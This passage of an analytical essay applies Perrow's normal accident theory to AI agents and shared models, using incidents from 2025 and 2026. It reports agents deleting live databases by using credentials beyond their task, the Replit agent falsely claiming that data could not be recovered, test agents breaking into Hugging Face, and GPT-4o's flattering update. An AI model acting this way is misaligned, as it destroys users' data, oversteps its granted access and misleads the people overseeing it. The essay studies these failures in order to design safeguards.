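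These sources of reach also combine. An agent that can read files and contact outside services can use any access token it finds in those files, so it may be able to do much more than its settings suggest.

### One task under three grants

Suppose a car rental firm asks an agent to remove duplicates from its list of 40,000 customers. The agent treats people with the same name as one person, so it selects 2,000 entries to delete, including 300 that belong to separate customers.

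| What the agent may do | When customers are affected | How staff can correct the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft a list that a person must approve** | Only after approval | Reject the list |
| **Change a copy with version history** | Only after staff replace the live list with the copy | Discard the copy or return to an earlier version |
| **Change the live list** | Within seconds | Restore a backup, then re-enter everything added since |

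The model makes the same mistake each time, but only the last arrangement is tightly coupled. There, staff may not notice the mistake until a customer comes to the counter and their booking is missing. Restoring last night's backup would recover the 300 entries but erase today's new bookings.

The other two arrangements also have weaknesses. At ten seconds per entry, reading the whole draft would take more than five hours, so an employee would probably check a sample. Even a small sample should reveal a mistake that affects 15 percent of the entries, but it would probably miss one that affects two or three customers. If the agent works on a copy, the live list keeps changing, and staff who simply replace the live list with the copy will lose anyone who signed up while the agent was working.

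Advice can also cause harm if the person acting on it does not check it. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that one of several incidents on its shopping site began when an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

### The Replit database

Replit sells a service in which an agent builds applications from customers' plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with it when the agent deleted the application's live database. SaaStr says the deletion wiped out 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

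Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only text given to the model and did not change the agent's access. Replit also used a single database for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realized, so commands that would otherwise have deleted only test data destroyed the real records.

The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data. In the placement formula, a false statement about a backup lengthens the time needed to correct a fault, so it can tighten coupling even when the backup is intact.

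Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company separated the test database from the live one, and its documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Changes the agent makes to the test database's structure still reach the live one when the customer publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a careless approval could still cause data loss.

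Another hidden link lasted until June 2026, when Replit shut down the databases that some applications shared. Under an older system, customers who copied an application also copied the address of its database, so both applications used the same one. Customers could create this common-mode connection without knowing it.

### The Amazon interruption

In 2026 the Financial Times reported that a coding agent's changes had led to a 13-hour outage of a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, the previous December. Engineers had let the agent, Kiro, work on a problem without oversight. Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to review their changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report.

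Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident at AWS. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon said an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

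In both accounts, the permissions were too broad, and Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have caused the same damage. But the permissions only determined what the agent could do. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair before deleting anything, although nobody can check that now. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which protects against both bad plans and overly broad permissions.

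### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. This is the best-documented case of 2026 because both PocketOS and its hosting provider published detailed accounts.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send the hosting provider, Railway, a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

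Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The command also made the volume's backups disappear from the customer's screen.

Crane blames Railway for giving every token full permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

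The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their reservations. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from disaster backups it kept at another site, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether this was possible. The data was back by April 27, according to a post by Crane that Tom's Hardware quotes.

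When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and he called the list a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything afterward. The Replit agent's statement that recovery was impossible sounded just as certain. The record of the command is much better evidence.

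### Applying the strict test

The Replit and Amazon cases were component failure accidents by Perrow's test. Ordinary precautions include keeping test data separate from live data and having a second person review risky changes. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that the company's outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

The PocketOS incident comes closer to being a system accident, but it also fails the test because ordinary care at either company would have prevented most of the harm. The token's hidden permissions, the lack of a deletion delay and the loss of the backups would each have done less harm alone, and Crane could see none of these problems from his side. But Railway had already judged deletion risky enough to delay it in the dashboard, and PocketOS had no recent backup of its own elsewhere.

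Microsoft's email service failed on November 12, 2026, for a less predictable reason that didn't involve an agent. Infobae's *Outlook, los vuelos y Apple fallaron en seis días* (2026) summarizes Microsoft's report. A faulty update had run for more than three months without trouble. Then routine work took about 14 percent of the servers out of service, a network problem sent the email system traffic from another Microsoft product, and demand in North America reached its daily peak. In about two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding. Microsoft had tested the update on older machines, where the fault hardly appeared, so better testing might have caught it. But the accident still depended on an unusual combination of conditions, while the agent accidents mostly resulted from too much access.

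### Faults within agents and between them

Research on agent software also finds many ordinary faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a sample of 385 from 13,602 fault reports and repairs in 40 open-source projects. It sorts the faults into 34 types, which occurred in the reasoning loop, the tools, the surrounding software and elsewhere. The most common root cause, at 28 percent, was data in a different format from the one another program expected. Another 22 percent came from changes in outside software that the agent relied on.

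The faults often appeared in a different part of the system from where they began. For example, an agent's request to a service might fail because another component had not renewed an expired token. Weak error handling and sparse logs made simple mistakes hard to diagnose. This supports placing these agents toward the complex side of Perrow's chart, although ordinary software has such faults too.

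Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, most of whom said the classification covered the faults they had encountered. But the 385 faults in the sample were ones that developers had noticed and fixed in public code, and only 37 came from finished applications. The sample cannot show how often agents cause accidents, and it would probably omit an agent that worked as designed but had too much access.

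Failures can also arise between agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined about 150 recorded runs in which several agents shared a task. They found 14 types of failure in three classes: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. In the second class, an agent might withhold information that another needed or ignore what another had reported. Shah and colleagues object that this classification is less useful for repairs because it does not link failures to the components that produced them.

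In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were communicating, based on Greenblatt's inquiry with the evaluation organization METR.

Larger failures between agents remain mostly projections. Besides the power grid scenario, Darius and colleagues imagine a welfare system in which interacting agents gradually begin to score citizens, though nobody designed them to. Such scoring is a possibility to watch for. If all the agents ran on the same model, they could also share its errors.

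### Woods on misbehaving agents

David Woods, a safety scientist at Ohio State University, expects more misbehavior as people give software more authority. In his slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), he calls automation "strong and wrong" when it is capable and powerful but mistaken about its situation. He draws on a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about literal-minded machines. Such a machine does the right thing for the world its internal model represents, but the real world is different. At PocketOS, deleting a test volume might have been a reasonable repair, but the volume held live data.

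Woods relies partly on Michael Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that links between automated systems could spread a failure that would otherwise have stayed in one place. One system could also hide another's faulty behavior, or compensate for it until the crew found it harder to recover the aircraft. In some cases, hidden links could make safeguards designed to be independent fail together. Pilots often resolved the trouble by changing which systems were in control.

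Eighteen selected events cannot show how often automation prevents accidents, and aircraft systems mostly follow written rules. But these mechanisms could also affect software agents, because the mechanisms depend more on how programs are connected than on how they were written. Woods recommends testing how well people and agents coordinate during disruptions, and giving people a display of what the agents will do next. That display would be hard to build for agents based on language models, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

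### A component that makes up its own steps

To judge an ordinary plant, an analyst can list its parts and ask how each might affect the others. The list may be long and some connections may be hidden, but a pump does not look for new pipes. An agent can use a connection that nobody intended it to use. If it can choose from 20 tools at each step, a ten-step task has this many possible sequences:

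20¹⁰ ≈ 10 trillion

Most of the sequences of actions an agent could take would be useless, and the model would never produce them. But engineers cannot review the rest in advance, and the same request may lead to a different sequence the next time. A list of known interactions used to place an agent on Perrow's chart will therefore be incomplete.

People also improvise, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, but agents improvise in places where designers expected only fixed scripts. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's programming interface carried out any command with a valid token because scripts needed it to. People normally used the dashboard, which asked for confirmation and let them undo a deletion. The agent chose its own steps, as a person would, but acted through the programming interface, which nobody had designed for that combination of independent choice and immediate execution.

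### Whether logs, backups and narrow permissions restore slack

The usual reply is that engineers do not need to predict every sequence if they can limit what any sequence can do. If none of the credentials an agent can reach allow it to delete live data, none of those 10 trillion sequences can delete it. A permission limit blocks the forbidden step, as an interlock does, while an instruction leaves the agent able to take it, as the incidents affecting Replit's and PocketOS's customers showed.

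Backups provide slack after a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 an agent deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. He recovered the files through the storage service Dropbox. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that a Swedish television production lost a finished season shortly before its broadcast and that the backup system had failed. The broadcaster blamed human factors and did not confirm that an agent was responsible. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but the broadcast moved to 2027.

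The case for these measures is convincing for most office and programming work. They can make an agent loosely coupled even though its steps remain unpredictable, which puts it in the same cell of Perrow's chart as a university. But each measure has limits. Logs shorten diagnosis only if someone reads them in time. A backup cannot recall a payment or a confidential email. A limit on one route does little if another route is open, as PocketOS found when its agent bypassed the dashboard. Railway closed that gap within days, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) says deletions through the programming interface now also wait 48 hours.

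Owners also have a reason to give up this slack, since every approval takes time. Some engineers want agents to respond first when an online service fails, which would require permission to change live systems without waiting for a person. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post by a reliability engineer, accepts that such agents will often succeed but predicts that one will someday make a difficult incident worse through repeated repairs before anyone steps in. Knight Capital's staff made an incident worse with their own manual repairs in 2012. Engineers could reduce the danger by limiting how many repairs an agent may attempt before it must stop.

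### Recorded harm and projected harm

The recorded harm is mostly lost data, interrupted services and repair work. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. A Russian news summary, РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, says the researchers examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies and 137 involved actual damage, including 65 cases of deleted data. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures and miss those that companies kept quiet, so these figures do not give an accident rate.

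None of the accidents described here killed anyone. Shah and colleagues warn that faulty agents in health care, transportation or energy could cause deaths, but this is a projection about future uses. An agent that can edit only a sales database could not kill hundreds of people, but one with an engineer's credentials at a chemical plant could contribute to a catastrophe there. Independent interlocks would still protect the plant, unless the agent's credentials also let it change their settings or switch them off.

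Office networks and physical systems are also more connected than they may appear. On November 13, 2026, US regulators stopped all airline departures for more than four hours after a newly installed router in Arkansas flooded the air traffic network with data. About 12,400 flights were canceled that day, according to Infobae. Nobody has linked the failure to an agent, and keeping aircraft on the ground was a safe response. But an agent that maintains such a network could disrupt a whole country's flights without access to any aircraft. To judge an agent's catastrophic potential, an analyst needs to examine both the systems it can change and what depends on them.

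### Placement

The system here consists of one organization's agents and their tools, credentials and memory, along with the systems they can change, the backups and the staff who supervise them. It also includes a hosting provider's controls where these determine whether someone can undo a change. It excludes the general-purpose model behind the agents and that model's other users. "Without machine learning" means staff and fixed scripts do the same work. "Advising" means a person must approve each change.

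| | Interactions | Coupling | Catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without machine learning** | Moderately complex: scripts follow known steps, but services have hidden links | Loose where staff can undo changes; tight where a command takes effect at once and permanently | Below Perrow's threshold for ordinary business data; otherwise that of the systems staff and scripts control |
| **Machine learning advising** | Moderately complex, with errors from outdated or misread information | Loose if reviewers check the drafts; tighter if they approve by habit | Little changed while people review each action |
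| **Machine learning acting** | Complex: the agent chooses its own steps and can find unintended connections | Loose in a copy with version history; tight with direct, irreversible access to live systems | Below Perrow's threshold in the cases described; hundreds of deaths possible if an agent can control a dangerous system and disable its safeguards |

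## Whether a general-purpose model has one position or many

A general-purpose model is a single trained AI model that organizations use in many unrelated applications. The language model behind a software agent, for example, may also summarize patient records, answer bank customers and explain alarms to engineers. Scholars who apply Perrow's theory to AI disagree about where such a model belongs on his chart. Some give AI a single point, and some give each application its own. Others regard a model as only one part of a system and argue that nobody can place it without considering the rest of that system.

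A regulator who gives AI one position on the chart would treat a homework helper like a reactor's control room, while one who looks only at separate applications could miss a fault that affects all of them on the same day.

### AI as a single point

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added two points to Perrow's chart, "Current AI" and "Future AI Models". They considered AI already complex but not yet tightly coupled, and expected future models to be both.

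They first point to size and opacity as evidence of complexity. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can work out from them how it will respond to a new input. They also compare translation programs. Older ones worked in steps, such as labeling each word's grammatical role, replacing the words and adding the right endings, and engineers could check the result of each step. Now a single neural network does the whole job, without those intermediate results to check.

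On coupling, they argued that "few systems pipe models together", meaning that developers rarely fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change and were concerned by a suggestion at a conference to combine self-driving cars with language models.

Bianchi and colleagues also add availability and incompleteness to Perrow's factors. Few organizations can build a reactor, but anyone can download a model and run it on ordinary hardware, so failures can begin in many places. Models are incomplete in that they are right only part of the time and often do worse on data unlike their training data, whereas people expect a power plant to work whenever conditions are normal.

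Availability and incompleteness are both real factors, but neither determines a system's position on the chart. Availability increases the number of systems, and therefore the number of accidents, even if no system's position changes. Incompleteness describes how often a part fails. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether we would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 percent of the time, and suggest that the answer depends on what happens when it doesn't. What happens then depends on the rest of the plant.

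Bianchi and colleagues' premise about coupling did not last. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) begins from the opposite observation, that developers increasingly combine several models' answers, assign models to criticize one another, and divide tasks among many copies. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that communicated during the Hugging Face break-in are an extreme case. Bianchi and colleagues also assumed that AI systems were highly specialized, which general-purpose models are not.

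However, more links between models do not necessarily mean tighter coupling. Bianchi and colleagues, like Dulac and colleagues, define coupling by how connected the parts are, not by how much slack there is between them. Five models that pass a draft report along overnight are closely connected, but an editor who reads it in the morning can still throw it away. One of the essay's examples of tight coupling is children who ordered toys through Amazon's voice assistant without their parents' knowledge, but parents can usually cancel such an order or return the toys.

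Their proposed remedy also counts against a single point. They recommend that a car controlled through a language model ask the user to confirm each operation, which would loosen the coupling. The model would be the same with or without the confirmation screen, so its position must depend on how people use it. (The screen would be no help in emergency braking, as the timing of the Uber crash shows.)

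### AI as a push in one direction

*Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, an essay in the American magazine *Reason*, puts AI systems beside nuclear plants and space missions. Its main example is Zillow, a property website that used a machine-learning model to decide which houses to buy and resell. By November 2021, Zillow had sold only 17,000 of the 27,000 homes it had bought. It closed its home-buying business, wrote off $304 million and cut a quarter of its staff.

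Zillow's losses on the houses it bought are a weak example of tight coupling. The losses came from a bad forecast and were hard to reverse, but Zillow bought the houses over several years, and its managers could have stopped buying while they checked the forecasts.

The essay also reports an argument by Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher whose 2021 workshop paper *Loss of Control* applied Perrow's theory to AI. Chan argues that AI tends to make whatever it is used in more complex and more tightly coupled. Designers may learn only after an accident that some feature of the world matters. A program also depends on the features people chose for it and on instruments that may be faulty.

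Chan's claim is about the direction in which systems move on the chart, so different systems can start from different places. The cases in trading, grids, pipelines and driverless cars mostly support him on complexity, since software that acts usually adds feedback or shared parts. They support him less on coupling. A sepsis alert can give a nurse several extra hours, and a program that can only stop an oil pipeline gives operators more time to find a leak.

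Reason offers a better argument that AI tightens coupling. If a company trains a program only to maximize output, the program will not keep reserve stocks, because they cost money. Owners can preserve slack if they accept smaller savings, as Google did with its cooling controller.

### Positions that depend on the use

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argues that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. These applications are opaque and act too quickly for people to stop them, and competition pushes their owners to use them before testing them thoroughly. Adding safeguards such as monitors and automatic cutoffs may not help much, because each is another part that can fail unnoticed.

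But Maas exempts uses in which human institutions slow down the result. His example is software that advises courts on sentencing or imprisonment. The software may be biased, but a judge does not have to act within seconds, so officials have time to notice errors in individual cases or in the statistics. He qualifies this with "for now", since a court could later automate the decision.

This exemption covers a large part of current use, including most advice in hospitals and any agent whose work needs human approval. But it depends on people properly checking the system's output. Maas himself cites the Patriot air-defense batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The operators could have refused, but they trusted the system and authorized wrong actions by habit.

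Maas also sees less danger in health care, transportation and infrastructure, because everyone involved wants safe operation and has a reason to share lessons. This may reduce accidents over the years, but it doesn't give an operator more time to respond during one. Neither exemption applies to rival armed forces. Maas warns of a "flash war", in which competing military systems escalate a conflict as quickly as trading programs spread the 2010 crash.

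He ends by calling for research into which sectors and applications have the features that produce normal accidents. That request makes sense only if applications differ. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly write that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions". An analyst has to identify which parts affect each other and how, not just call the technology complex.

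### Opaque parts and complex interactions

Much of the case for a single position rests on opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a model produced its output. Several of these writers equate opacity with one of Perrow's axes. Bianchi and colleagues infer complexity from a model's size and the lack of checkpoints inside it. Maas includes "black-boxed" processing units in his definition of a complex system. John Sviokla, a management expert whom Reason quotes, says that a system is "de facto tightly coupled" if he cannot look inside it, because he can only use its output or reject it.

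Sviokla's conclusion does not follow from Perrow's definition. The option to reject an output is a buffer that works only if the person has time to use it. A clinician in Nairobi could ignore a yellow rating from GPT-4o without knowing how the model produced it.

Opacity is more closely related to complexity than to coupling, because an opaque part limits what operators can understand. But Perrow's complexity axis concerns how parts affect one another, and a system can be opaque without being complex in this sense, or the reverse.

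| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts that engineers can read** | An assembly line | The flash crash of 2010: programs with written rules disturbed one another |
| **Opaque parts** | A learned leak detector that can only sound an alarm | An agent that chooses its own steps across live systems |

A useful test is whether a full explanation of one part would have revealed the accident in advance. Explaining the sell program would not have revealed the flash crash, because the program's rule was already simple enough to state in one sentence. Explaining a learned leak detector that flags every startup as a leak might reveal much more.

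The two problems also need different remedies. Tools that explain a model's behavior reduce opacity, while removing shared parts or adding separate databases reduces hidden interactions. For example, an explanation tool for a coding agent does not remove or restrict an access token that can delete the company's data.

Maas also uses "common-mode failure" loosely, for cases where nobody can tell whether an error began in a sensor, the training data or somewhere else. Those are problems of diagnosis, but a general-purpose model can be a common-mode connection in Perrow's own sense.

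### The model as a shared part

Perrow's definitions support treating the model as a component. A model stored on a disk has no operators, procedures or time limit, so it can't be rated on either axis. Williams and Yampolskiy's advice to repeat an analysis with different boundaries also supports this.

Safety researchers make a similar point about testing. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on decades of work on automated machinery and argues that examining technical components alone cannot explain accidents with AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) observes that AI evaluation tends to focus on the model, so it can miss the ways an assistant fails once people and institutions depend on it. The latter paper came from Google DeepMind, which builds such models.

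Placing each application separately on the chart misses the links created by a shared model. A hospital, a software company and a grid operator that all use the same model are linked through it, even if they have no other connection. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a failure that spreads from one system to the next from several failures with a common cause. The 2003 blackout spread from line to line, whereas a faulty model could make all three organizations fail at the same time without any of them affecting the others.

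The provider's service therefore needs its own place on the chart, with a system boundary that includes everyone who depends on it. Two incidents at OpenAI show how such a service can fail.

On December 11, 2024, ChatGPT and the programming interface that other companies use to reach OpenAI's models were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's report, engineers had installed new monitoring software across its server clusters. The software made every server send demanding requests to its cluster's control system at once, which overwhelmed it. Tests on a smaller cluster had shown no problem. Servers kept temporary copies of one another's network addresses, so they kept working for a while and the installation continued. When the copies expired, services could no longer find each other, and the overload kept engineers out of the control system they needed for the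 repair.

The stored addresses were a buffer, but they delayed the warning until the fault had spread. That is a complex interaction, and the outage comes closer to a system accident than most of the agent failures. A slower installation would probably have limited the outage, so it may still not count as a system accident under Perrow's test of ordinary care.

The second incident involved behavior. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became markedly more flattering, agreeing with users' doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its review, the company said that several changes had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that together they may have caused the flattery. Its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had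 given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Harmless changes that combine to produce a harmful result are typical of system accidents. But the testers' unease was a warning, and a test for flattery would have been an ordinary precaution, so I would class this as a component failure accident, though with some hesitation.

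The update applied to ChatGPT, and nobody has reported that it reached Penda's clinic assistant, which also ran on GPT-4o. Companies that use OpenAI's API can usually choose a dated version of a model that does not change. This is a buffer, because each company can test a new version and switch when the company is ready. It does not help during an outage, when every version may be unavailable.

An outage is easier to notice than a change in the model's behavior. A clinic knows it has to manage without its assistant when the assistant stops responding, but if the assistant starts agreeing with staff more often, the clinic may mistake this for an improvement in their work.

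### Whether different models fail separately

Maas recommends a variety of AI designs so that one fault does not affect everyone. A second provider protects well against an outage, unless both providers rent the same servers or customers overload the second by switching all at once. It protects less well against wrong answers, because different models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. One of its datasets contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when from different companies.

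This matters when one model checks another. Suppose two models each answer 10,000 such questions and get 1,000 wrong. If their errors were independent and random, both would be wrong on about 100 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 33. But both models tend to get the hard questions wrong. If both were wrong on 500 questions and agreed on 60 percent of those, they would give the same wrong answer 300 times. A program that looks for disagreements would miss those 300 errors, about nine times as many as if the errors were independent. The check would still be worth having, because it would catch the first model's other 700 errors.

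Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

With a variety of language models, the figure was about 20 percent, compared with 75 percent if every firm used one model and the same job description. Variety therefore helped a great deal, though far less than independence would have. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so the remaining overlap may not all be error.

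Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the similarity if one wrong answer is especially tempting. Tieman and Markou corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of questions. They used the other models' answers to estimate how often a pair would agree on a wrong answer by chance, then calculated:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A result of 0 means no more agreement than chance. The study also measured how similarly the models wrote on unrelated topics by compressing pairs of responses together, since texts with similar patterns compress into less space. Agreement beyond chance was 0.167 for the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike, so choosing models that write differently might roughly halve it. But the relationship was modest, and the study did not test models with tools or memory.

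Research on programming gives similar results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that programs written by different models often fail on the same inputs, and that the overlap grows for unusual inputs, when a backup matters most. Rewording the request made almost no difference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that combining models brought less than half the reliability gain expected if they failed independently. It recommends remeasuring the overlap after every model update and notes that no combination of models can correct a mistake in their shared instructions.

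Human programmers are not fully independent either. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, a critic of Perrow, in which separately written versions of a program failed together. The right comparison for a second model is therefore a second person with similar training, who would also share some of the first person's mistakes.

These findings undermine the common Swiss cheese picture of safety, in which an accident happens only when the holes in layers of protection line up by chance. Kroll and colleagues object that this picture assumes random failures, while real risk depends on how a system is built. Two models trained on much the same text are likely to share some weaknesses.

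### One model placed four times

Suppose it is April 5, and a British hospital, a software company and a grid operator all use the same model. An update makes the model read dates in the American order, so it now takes 03/04 to mean March 4 instead of April 3.

In the hospital, a patient began a ten-day course of antibiotics on 03/04. The advice tool misreads the date as March 4 and concludes that the course has ended, so it gives no warning when a doctor prescribes a second drug that reacts badly with the antibiotic. The doctor or the pharmacist can still see both drugs on the patient's chart, but without a warning they have no reason to look.

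At the software company, an agent is assigned to delete backups more than 30 days old. It reads the date 03/04 as March 4 instead of April 3, calculates that a two-day-old backup is 32 days old, and deletes it. Nobody reviews the command. If the company's live data fails that afternoon, the company can't restore it from that backup.

Two weeks of repairs to a power line began on 03/04. The control room's assistant concludes that the line is back in service and recommends sending power through it. The operator rejects the advice because her display shows that the line is disconnected. During a cascade, she would have no time to check the advice against her display.

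Each organization would probably treat its mistake as a local problem. Only the provider could connect the three mistakes, and only if all three organizations reported what had happened. If they had switched from the old version on different days, the first to switch could have warned the others.

Each of the first three systems in the table consists of one organization with its staff, software and safeguards. The last consists of the provider, its model and servers, and all three users.

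| | Interactions | Coupling | Catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital advice tool** | Complex: indirect information, and advice that affects later records | Loose if clinicians have time to check and do not rely on the absence of a warning | Below Perrow's threshold |
| **Coding agent with access to live systems** | Complex: the agent chooses its own steps | Tight for deletions that nobody can undo | Below Perrow's threshold for ordinary business data |
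| **Grid control-room assistant** | Moderately complex | Looser before a cascade if operators can check the advice; tight once one begins | Borderline, as for the grid itself |
| **The shared model service** | Complex: a common-mode connection between otherwise separate organizations | Tight if an update or outage reaches every user at once; looser if users can keep an old version and work without the model | At least that of its most dangerous user, and greater if several users have given up their own checks |
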